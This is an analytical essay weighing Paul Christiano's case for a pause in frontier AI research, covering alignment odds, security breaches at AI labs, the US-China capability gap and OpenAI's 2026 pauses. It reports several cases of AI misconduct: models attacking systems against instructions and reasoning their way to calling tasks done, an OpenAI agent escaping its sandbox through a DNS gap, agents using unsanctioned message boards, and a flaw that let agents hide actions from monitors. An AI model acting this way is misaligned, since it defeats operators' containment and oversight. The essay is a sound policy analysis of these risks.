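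Christiano gives no single alignment method better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Combining several methods could improve the odds, but they probably wouldn't succeed or fail independently. If they did, three methods with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. But better graders, monitoring and training on good reasoning all require a person or program to tell good behavior from bad, so a system that could reliably deceive its judges would defeat all three.

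The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves. According to Häggström, Christiano expects things to end badly unless these systems come up with something people haven't thought of yet. They would have to be trustworthy, and motivated reasoning is a serious flaw in a safety researcher. A model that finds reasons to call its task finished could persuade itself, and perhaps its supervisors, that an alignment method works.

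### The more hopeful reading

Ordinary precautions could have prevented most of these incidents. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and the break-ins that Anthropic reported all followed a configuration error. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. OpenAI paused some of its work after its incidents. The agents did little lasting damage, and their aim was only to pass a test. METR found no attempt to deceive people in the reasoning about falsified records that it examined.

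The problem may also be rare and becoming less common. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work other than cybersecurity, and found no others as severe as the four it already knew about. It regards Mythos 5 as an outlier and reports that biased reasoning has become less common across its models over time. Even Mythos 5 obeyed the instruction not to attack in 22 of 25 replays. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and the newest OpenAI model in AISI's comparison attacked more often than its predecessors.

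Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much to infer from Patel's observation that current AIs mostly "seem to be pretty nice". Good behavior in everyday use is real evidence, because everyday use covers far more situations than any test. It is weaker evidence about how AIs would behave if they vastly outnumbered and outthought people, because today's models have little to gain from turning on their users and would probably fail if they tried.

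Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices, and he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defenses against badly built ones.

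Christiano agrees that choices matter, since his estimates rise sharply if developers go at full speed. He is much less confident that developers could make the right choices in time. Holding a model back when something looks wrong works only if someone is checking for problems, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own incidents. Amodei writes that his company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. By then it would also need to have kept its models from anyone who wouldn't stop.

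## Break-ins and leaks at the leading laboratories

Christiano said in his interview that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gotten into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruders reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks this access was enough to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. If he is right, a leading developer that wants to slow down can't count on keeping its lead.

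### RAND's security levels

Christiano says that laboratory security isn't strong enough, and Patel's transcript links this statement to a research brief from RAND, an American policy research institute. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
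|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
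| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most recent detailed estimates of laboratories' security levels date from 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop most attackers other than states. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company specifically. This puts the standard near SL3 against outsiders and lower against Anthropic's own staff. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* assumed that a leading laboratory would be at SL2 in early 2026 and working toward SL3. Security may have improved since then, but neither estimate comes close to SL4, the lowest level meant to withstand a state.

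The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that its models already need SL3 protection. Christiano's scenario would require at least SL4.

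### Hacktron at OpenAI

Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems in 2026 with the help of Claude, a competitor's model. Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they combined two flaws to reach employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They proved their access with a pull request (a proposed change to code), then told OpenAI about the flaws. The company paid them a $6,500 bounty.

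They had spent less than $3,000 on using AI models. Their own time cost more, but even with that included, the operation probably belongs near the SL2 row of RAND's table.

Hacktron did not demonstrate access to model weights. Code repositories are poorly suited to storing files of several terabytes, and a company can protect its weights well while leaving its code exposed. The code and the employ 
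ees' ChatGPT accounts that Hacktron reached could both reveal methods, since the accounts may contain code and research questions that staff have pasted into them.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

In October the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than twelve hours, through flaws in other companies' business software. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral was founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

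Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said the agents had reached only information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, not its source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, and that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its rules for outside security testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both companies have a commercial interest in their own version, since an alarming finding gains customers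 for a security startup like Cathedral and could lose Anthropic some.

Their factual accounts are mostly compatible. The subject of the Slack messages and meeting transcripts matters most for Christiano's argument. Discussions of training experiments would help a rival build a model, while discussions of sales would only be embarrassing. Anthropic's description suggests they were the second kind.

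Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone. One laboratory would have difficulty fixing it alone because the flaws are in other companies' software.

### The recording device

The third case involves an employee. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted.

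OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. Prosecutors say security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there.

He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no proof that he took source code or customer data. It also saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding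 recording device in executive meeting room*.

Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's personal computer, many touching on possible trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) notes that the recordings date from throughout September. If the prosecutors are right, the recording began before that device was installed and weeks before it was found.

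A foreign government's involvement is unproven. Prosecutors cited frequent contact between the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters and a member of the Saudi royal family when arguing against his release, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. By December 3, prosecutors were seeking to revoke the bond, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

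### Could the intruders have taken most of the algorithms?

"Extremely unsophisticated" fairly describes the money and time involved, but it describes the people less accurately. Hacktron's researchers find security flaws for a living, and Cathedral built agents for the purpose. But neither had resources close to a state's, and a system at SL3 should have kept both out.

AI has also made RAND's table out of date in one respect, because its budgets are from 2024 and are based on people doing most of the hacking. A few thousand dollars spent on a current model buys a lot of skilled work, so one person can now attempt attacks that used to need a team. A laboratory that has kept the same defenses since 2024 is therefore less secure than it was then.

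The claim that such intruders could extract "most algorithmic work" is harder to accept. It is plausible for OpenAI, where Hacktron reached internal code. How much intruders could have taken depends on what was in the repository and whether the same access would have let them into others. Christiano's committee oversees security at OpenAI, so he may know of access that hasn't become public. For Anthropic, the claim conflicts with the company's statement that Cathedral's agents did not reach its source code. It could still be true if the Slack messages included research discussions, but Anthropic's account gives little reason to think so.

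In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how its AI was designed from a forum where employees discussed the latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. A rival might have learned from the details which ideas worked and avoided many failed experiments, but would still have had to write the code and get it to run on thousands of chips.

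Christiano is probably right that a cheap attack could yield valuable methods from at least one of the two companies. "Most" is his judgment, and there is too little public evidence to confirm it. His larger argument could still hold if the true share is smaller, because a state would bring far more people and money than Hacktron did and wouldn't stop once it had proved it could get in.

### Weights, written methods and what people remember

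Security measures can do the most to protect model weights, because the files are large, can stay on a few machines, and need to be copied by few people. One of the simplest protections is to limit how fast data can leave those machines. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model takes about 23 days to copy, which gives the company time to notice. The limit is harder to apply to a model with millions of customers, because its answers are also outgoing data.

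The same limit does not protect methods, because ten megabytes can hold several thousand pages of plain text and takes only ten seconds to transfer at one megabyte per second. Researchers also have to read and change the training code every day and discuss results with each other. A laboratory can divide the code so that each team sees only its own part, move sensitive discussions off general messaging services and watch for unusual copying. These measures make theft harder but also slow research, which helps explain why companies in a race accept loose security.

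AI agents make the problem worse, because an agent doing AI research needs the code as much as a human researcher does. The five OpenAI agents that got into the company's research computers in July weren't working for a foreign power, but an outsider who took control of such an agent would have an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

Security measures are least effective at protecting what researchers know. In August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), he left three days after selling about $7 million of company stock, and xAI says he admitted the theft in writing. Although a company can detect copied files and sue over them, it can't make a researcher forget an idea, and California law voids nearly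 all contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Researchers also publish some ideas deliberately, such as the Muon optimizer.

Methods can also leak through a microphone in a meeting room, which securing a computer network does not prevent. Searching rooms and vetting staff would help, and OpenAI found the recording device within about two days of its installation, but the alleged recordings from earlier in September suggest that such checks can miss a lot.

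The known cases mostly concern methods, but the case for Christiano's proposed pause is strongest if a rival can steal weights. In the earlier worked example, the leader kept 10 of its 18 months if a rival stole only its methods. A six-month pause that made theft of methods impossible would leave 12 months, so it would be worthwhile on average only if the chance of that theft was above 75%. For weights, the threshold was one in three. A twelve-month pause would leave only six months, fewer than if the rival stole the methods. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the leader has five times the rival's computing power, and stolen methods would matter more if that advantage were smaller.

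A halt to algorithmic research prevents leaks that security can't, because nobody can leak, remember or publish a method that nobody has developed. It is the only full protection for knowledge in people's heads, and that protection ends when research resumes. After that, better security could only slow the spread of methods.

### Is six to twelve months enough?

Whether Christiano's guess of possibly six to twelve months for better security is realistic depends on which attacker the laboratories need to stop.

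It seems reasonable for SL3. Much of the work is known engineering: keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, checking outside software and hiring people to find weaknesses by attacking the system. Anthropic was already aiming for roughly this level of protection against outsiders in 2025. The Hacktron and Cathedral cases show that other company systems still need work, but a company can fix particular flaws in days and move research discussions somewhere safer in weeks.

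But Christiano's main worry is that an adversary such as China could steal the technology, and preventing that calls for at least SL4. If the technology is superintelligence, a state would presumably make stealing it a top priority, which calls for SL5. RAND's requirements for SL5 include completely isolated networks for work on the weights, and special hardware that holds a model and lets out only its answers. RAND wrote in 2024 that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over the coming years. It also expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies. A company can't buy and install all of this in six months, particularly if it has to retrofit existing data centers.

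A pause would remove one of the main obstacles to tighter security. The main drawback of isolated networks and strict access rules is that they slow researchers down, which matters less while much of that research has stopped. Laboratories could also move engineers from capabilities to security and use their models to look for flaws, as Hacktron did from the outside. This might let a laboratory reach SL4 sooner than it could while doing capabilities research at full speed. A pause would help less with new hardware, vetting thousands of employees or rebuilding a data center. When research restarts, the rules will slow researchers down again, and the pressure to relax them will be greatest.

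His estimate is therefore more plausible for a big improvement in security than for protection from a determined state. That improvement could still be worth having, because an attack that needs a hundred people and a year is much less likely to succeed during an intelligence explosion than one that needs three people and $3,000. But if the laboratories needed SL5 and reaching it took 18 months, the pause would use up the entire lead in the worked example.

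### No known theft of weights by a state

None of these cases involves a state stealing the weights of a frontier model, which is mildly reassuring. The companies that have disclosed what intruders reached say the weights were safe, so keeping weights apart from ordinary business systems seems to stop attackers who get into those systems. However, these are the companies' own statements, and the outside researchers mostly had no reason to go further. Someone who wants a bounty stops after proving the flaw, whereas a spy would use the first system to look for a way into the next.

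The cases also aren't representative of all attacks. The public knows about Hacktron and Cathedral because the intruders reported themselves, which a foreign intelligence agency wouldn't do. Companies may also keep intrusions secret. OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

The lack of public reports of a state stealing frontier weights is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. As a rough calculation, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights, and that a theft would have a 30% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 15%, since 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15. The lack of reports would be much stronger evidence if laboratories reliably detected intrusions and had to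 disclose them.

States may also not have tried hard yet. They can already learn from published methods and from distillation, and a model that is out of date within months may not justify a top-priority operation. That would change if a laboratory had a model that could do AI research by itself. FBI director Kash Patel, commenting on the OpenAI arrest, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, so the US government evidently expects attempts. Christiano is concerned about theft at that later stage. A clean record from a period when the weights were worth much less is weak evidence that the laboratories could prevent it.

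## China: the size of the gap and the prospects for agreement

How much a stolen American model would help China depends on how far behind its laboratories are. The gap also determines what American developers would give up by pausing, because they could lose a short lead before the pause ended. Christiano assumes that a rival would catch up and wouldn't stop. There is much better evidence that a rival would catch up than that it wouldn't stop.

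### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at around four months. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on its capabilities index, and finds that the open ones have lagged by four months on average since January. The average difference in score is about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This comparison is a fair stand-in for the gap between the two countries because most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and the leading American ones do not. A Mozilla report also found that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that China's top models trailed by "several months or more".

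Other estimates of the gap are percentages. ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a 6% shortfall in performance in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. These percentages are hard to convert into time because, near the top of a test, the last three points can take as long to gain as the previous ten. The percentage can therefore shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

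Whether China appears ahead, level or behind also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) covers the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published results for. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12.

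All of these estimates compare released models, whereas Christiano worries about the theft of a model that a laboratory has not yet released. American laboratories have stronger models in-house, and METR used some of Anthropic's to estimate how fast the company is progressing. If the best in-house model is three months ahead of the best released one, the gap relevant to Christiano's concern is about seven months, unless Chinese laboratories hold their models back for just as long.

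Forecasts of the gap are higher. A late-November headline on *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures.

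### Methods and computing power

A laboratory can be only four months behind the leader in ability while having far fewer chips. At the growth rates given earlier (five times as much computing power a year, and methods that halve the computation needed every 8.4 months), the leader's effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, or 2.4-fold in four months. A Chinese laboratory with a fifth of the leader's computing power for training would therefore have to get about twice as much out of each chip to be only four months behind.

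Chinese researchers probably aren't that far ahead in methods. Distillation gives their models some ability that the researchers didn't have to develop from scratch, and developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. The true difference in computing power per training run may also be less than fivefold. But the calculation makes it unlikely that Chinese laboratories are far behind in methods. Bloomberg Intelligence describes them as taking a leaner approach, while American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance.

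In the earlier worked example, a rival needed eight months to rediscover the leader's methods. The true figure is probably much lower for the methods behind released models, which would mean that most of the American lead consists of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip Chinese companies can buy with a license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few while they tried to build their own.

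### Catching up without stealing anything

Chinese laboratories learn a lot from each other. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open publication keeps these laboratories close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. Developers elsewhere have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts the three frontier champions in the United States with China's rotating cast of dozens. If one Chinese company stumbled or decided to be careful, another would soon take its place.

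Chinese labs also learn from American models. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that the company had an internal platform for this that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

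Better evidence of how much distillation matters comes from a delay at Z.AI, also called Zhipu, after American companies made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only one anonymous source, but it suggests that some of China's speed depends on having American models to copy. Z.AI can still make progress without them, though. On November 23 it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says the model's new design matches models three or four times the size.

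The last route is renting chips abroad. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's GB300 to Chinese companies, but Kratsios said that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. American controls had focused on who received the chips, and a company that rents chips over the internet doesn't receive them.

### The licensing rule of November 19

The US government closed this gap in stages. In January 2026 it began to consider H200 sales to China case by case, under a rule published in the Federal Register that required applicants to list remote users with Chinese parent companies. On May 31 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a license wherever they are, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The House of Representatives had also voted 369 to 22 for a bill against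 remote access, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

The rule that took effect on November 19 covers rented computing power directly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Significant means above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of raw speed, in one data center or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned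 operations.

The limit covers any frontier training run but is much too high to stop small experiments on methods, so the rule should slow the training of Chinese models far more than the discovery of ideas. The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers, and a license requirement is weaker than a ban because the government can grant the license.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter. If each new model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out, Moonshot is ten months behind just before its next release. With a year between releases, that would rise to sixteen months. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because another laboratory will usually have released a newer model, but the same shortage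 would affect every laboratory that rents abroad. Z.AI's source thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The same rule formally abolished an export control on AI model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The repeal makes no difference to theft, which export licensing doesn't prevent, but it shows that the government is paying more attention to chips than to weights. The new restrictions protect chips, which are already hard to steal.

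### What a thief could do with Chinese chips

A shortage of chips would limit how much work a Chinese laboratory could get from a stolen model, but it wouldn't stop the laboratory from running it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with sixteen H200s between them can run a model with a trillion weights. A laboratory with 10,000 H200s could run about 600 copies, each handling many requests at a time. Moonshot already builds models with more than a trillion weights, so its engineers would know how to run the stolen one.

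The thief could also train the model further, remove its safeguards, and distill it freely, since no American company would be watching for suspicious accounts. It could put the copies to work on AI research, the use Christiano fears most. With fewer chips, the copies would work more slowly than the originals, but Parrack estimates that the difference in speed would be smaller than the difference in chips.

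Stolen methods alone would be worth less to a Chinese laboratory, especially now that the new rule makes training chips scarcer. If its methods are already nearly as good as those behind released American models, there is also less to steal. The most valuable secrets would be methods that American laboratories haven't yet used in released models, including whatever has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A method that halves the computation needed for a training run is worth as much as doubling the chips available for it, and no export control applies to a method that someone memorizes and takes home.

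### What the two governments have said

Bessent gave the American position in September, after several researchers at the leading laboratories had called for a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His prediction that China won't pause is untested, because the American government has ruled out a pause and so isn't offering China one.

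Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which the press called a hotline. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points from the Chinese side. The hotline doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, but it could be useful if a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into systems in the other country, since each government could find out whether the other had ordered the attack.

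At the summit Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). By November 20, the day after the two met again in Shenzhen, Trump's tone had changed, and he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said one of these is that a human must be involved in any major military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little.

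Four days before Trump's remark, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

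Chinese laboratories sound less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) looked for Chinese counterparts to the essays in which American laboratory heads warn about losing control, and concluded that nobody in China is writing them. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Chan told Congress that Chinese officials want AI for factories, hospitals and government services, and aren't aiming for human-level AI.

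If China's government isn't trying to build superintelligence, it gives up little by agreeing not to. But if it doesn't expect superintelligence, it has no reason to stop before reaching it, and its companies could build it while pursuing more ordinary goals. In September, Smith (2026) argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that a slowdown would need China to be "properly scared". The *Qiushi* article suggests that some people near the top of the Party are becoming scared, although fear could also lead them to race harder.

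American advocates of pacing leave China until late in their plans. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps, to be tried "to the extent this is possible". RAND's list of American strategies, as summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes a verified global halt, joint development of superintelligence with China, and stopping American frontier work while destroying foreign programs if necessary. RAND leaves open whether countries can restrain AI by cooperating, and recommends spending money now so that the government can still choose later.

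Premise 4 of Christiano's argument is reasonable for the next year, because no Chinese official or laboratory head quoted here has offered to slow down and the laboratories are working on self-improvement. The premise is much less certain over a longer period, and Bessent's unqualified "won't" is stronger than anything the Chinese government has said.

### Whether the rivalry rules out a pause

The older view is that rivalry with China makes a pause too risky for the United States. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China is still in the race. If so, even a lead of a few months could matter. With a gap of four months, a laboratory that stopped completely could lose its lead before a six-month pause ended.

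That assumes China would keep up its recent speed with nobody ahead to copy. Carlsmith's figure of a little over two years, for a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, doesn't account for copying. The true figure for China is probably between four months and two years, an uncomfortably wide range for anyone planning a pause. American laboratories would also make some progress under the version of the halt that Christiano described to Patel.

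Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it isn't clear which side they help. That may be true of testing and reporting rules, but it doesn't address the worry about a pause of six to twelve months, which would cause a much longer delay.

On the second reading, Harjas's, racing without security is what gives China the technology. China is just as serious a competitor on this reading, but one successful theft could end the lead.

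The earlier calculation of when a pause is worthwhile helps to choose between them. With a lead of seven months (four in released models and perhaps three more in-house), a six-month pause that prevents the theft of weights leaves a lead of one month. It is worthwhile on average only if the chance of theft without a pause is above 86%. If the new rule delays Chinese laboratories by another six months, the lead becomes thirteen months and the threshold falls to 46%. Even with that longer lead, the threshold for a twelve-month pause would be about 92%. These figures treat the pause as a complete stop, which understates the case for Christiano's proposal. They also assume that the pause makes theft impossible, which overstates the case, because six to twelve months is probably not enough to keep out a determined state.

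The older reading is right about a year-long stop by American companies alone. It is much less convincing about a short halt to algorithmic research, especially one that begins while Chinese laboratories are short of chips. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so Bessent's own department has reduced what the country would lose by pausing, while he says it can't pause.

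Bessent also calls the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. If Kratsios is right about how Moonshot built K3, American laboratories have been helping to make Chinese models more capable, and each advance they fail to protect gives Chinese developers a better model to learn from.

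## Slowdowns already tried, and models of what others would do

OpenAI stopped parts of its most advanced work twice in 2026, and Anthropic has put off its next large training run until January 2027, although Bessent says the United States can't pause. These slowdowns were much narrower than the halt Christiano wants, but they show which work a leading developer is willing to stop and how soon that work starts again.

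### OpenAI's two-week pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided what could resume, one kind of work at a time. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

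OpenAI described the rest of the slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, and safety and alignment work moved to the more secure systems first. OpenAI did not mention halting pre-training or research on new methods.

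OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

Despite the slowdown, OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, at most five weeks after raising the alarm about it. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. No joint pause has followed.

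### The halt in September

On September 20 an OpenAI agent working in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Detection was much faster than before the July attack, when agents had used unsanctioned message boards for about two months. The escape suggests that containment had improved less, since it came only weeks after OpenAI had paused training to strengthen its systems.

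On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using them with tools inside the company. The halt lasted until October 1. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems.

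OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its top models, but without internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

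OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it judged for itself when that was so. It expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Outside checks were incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but as of October neither organization had verified the fixes.

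This slowdown came closer than any other so far to halting capabilities research, because it took the best models away from the researchers who used them. But it didn't stop people from working on better methods. It also ended six days after OpenAI announced it, while Christiano thinks better security would take at least months.

Rivals didn't match it. Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freeze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and pause nonessential training, but it was responding to its own incidents. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

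### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

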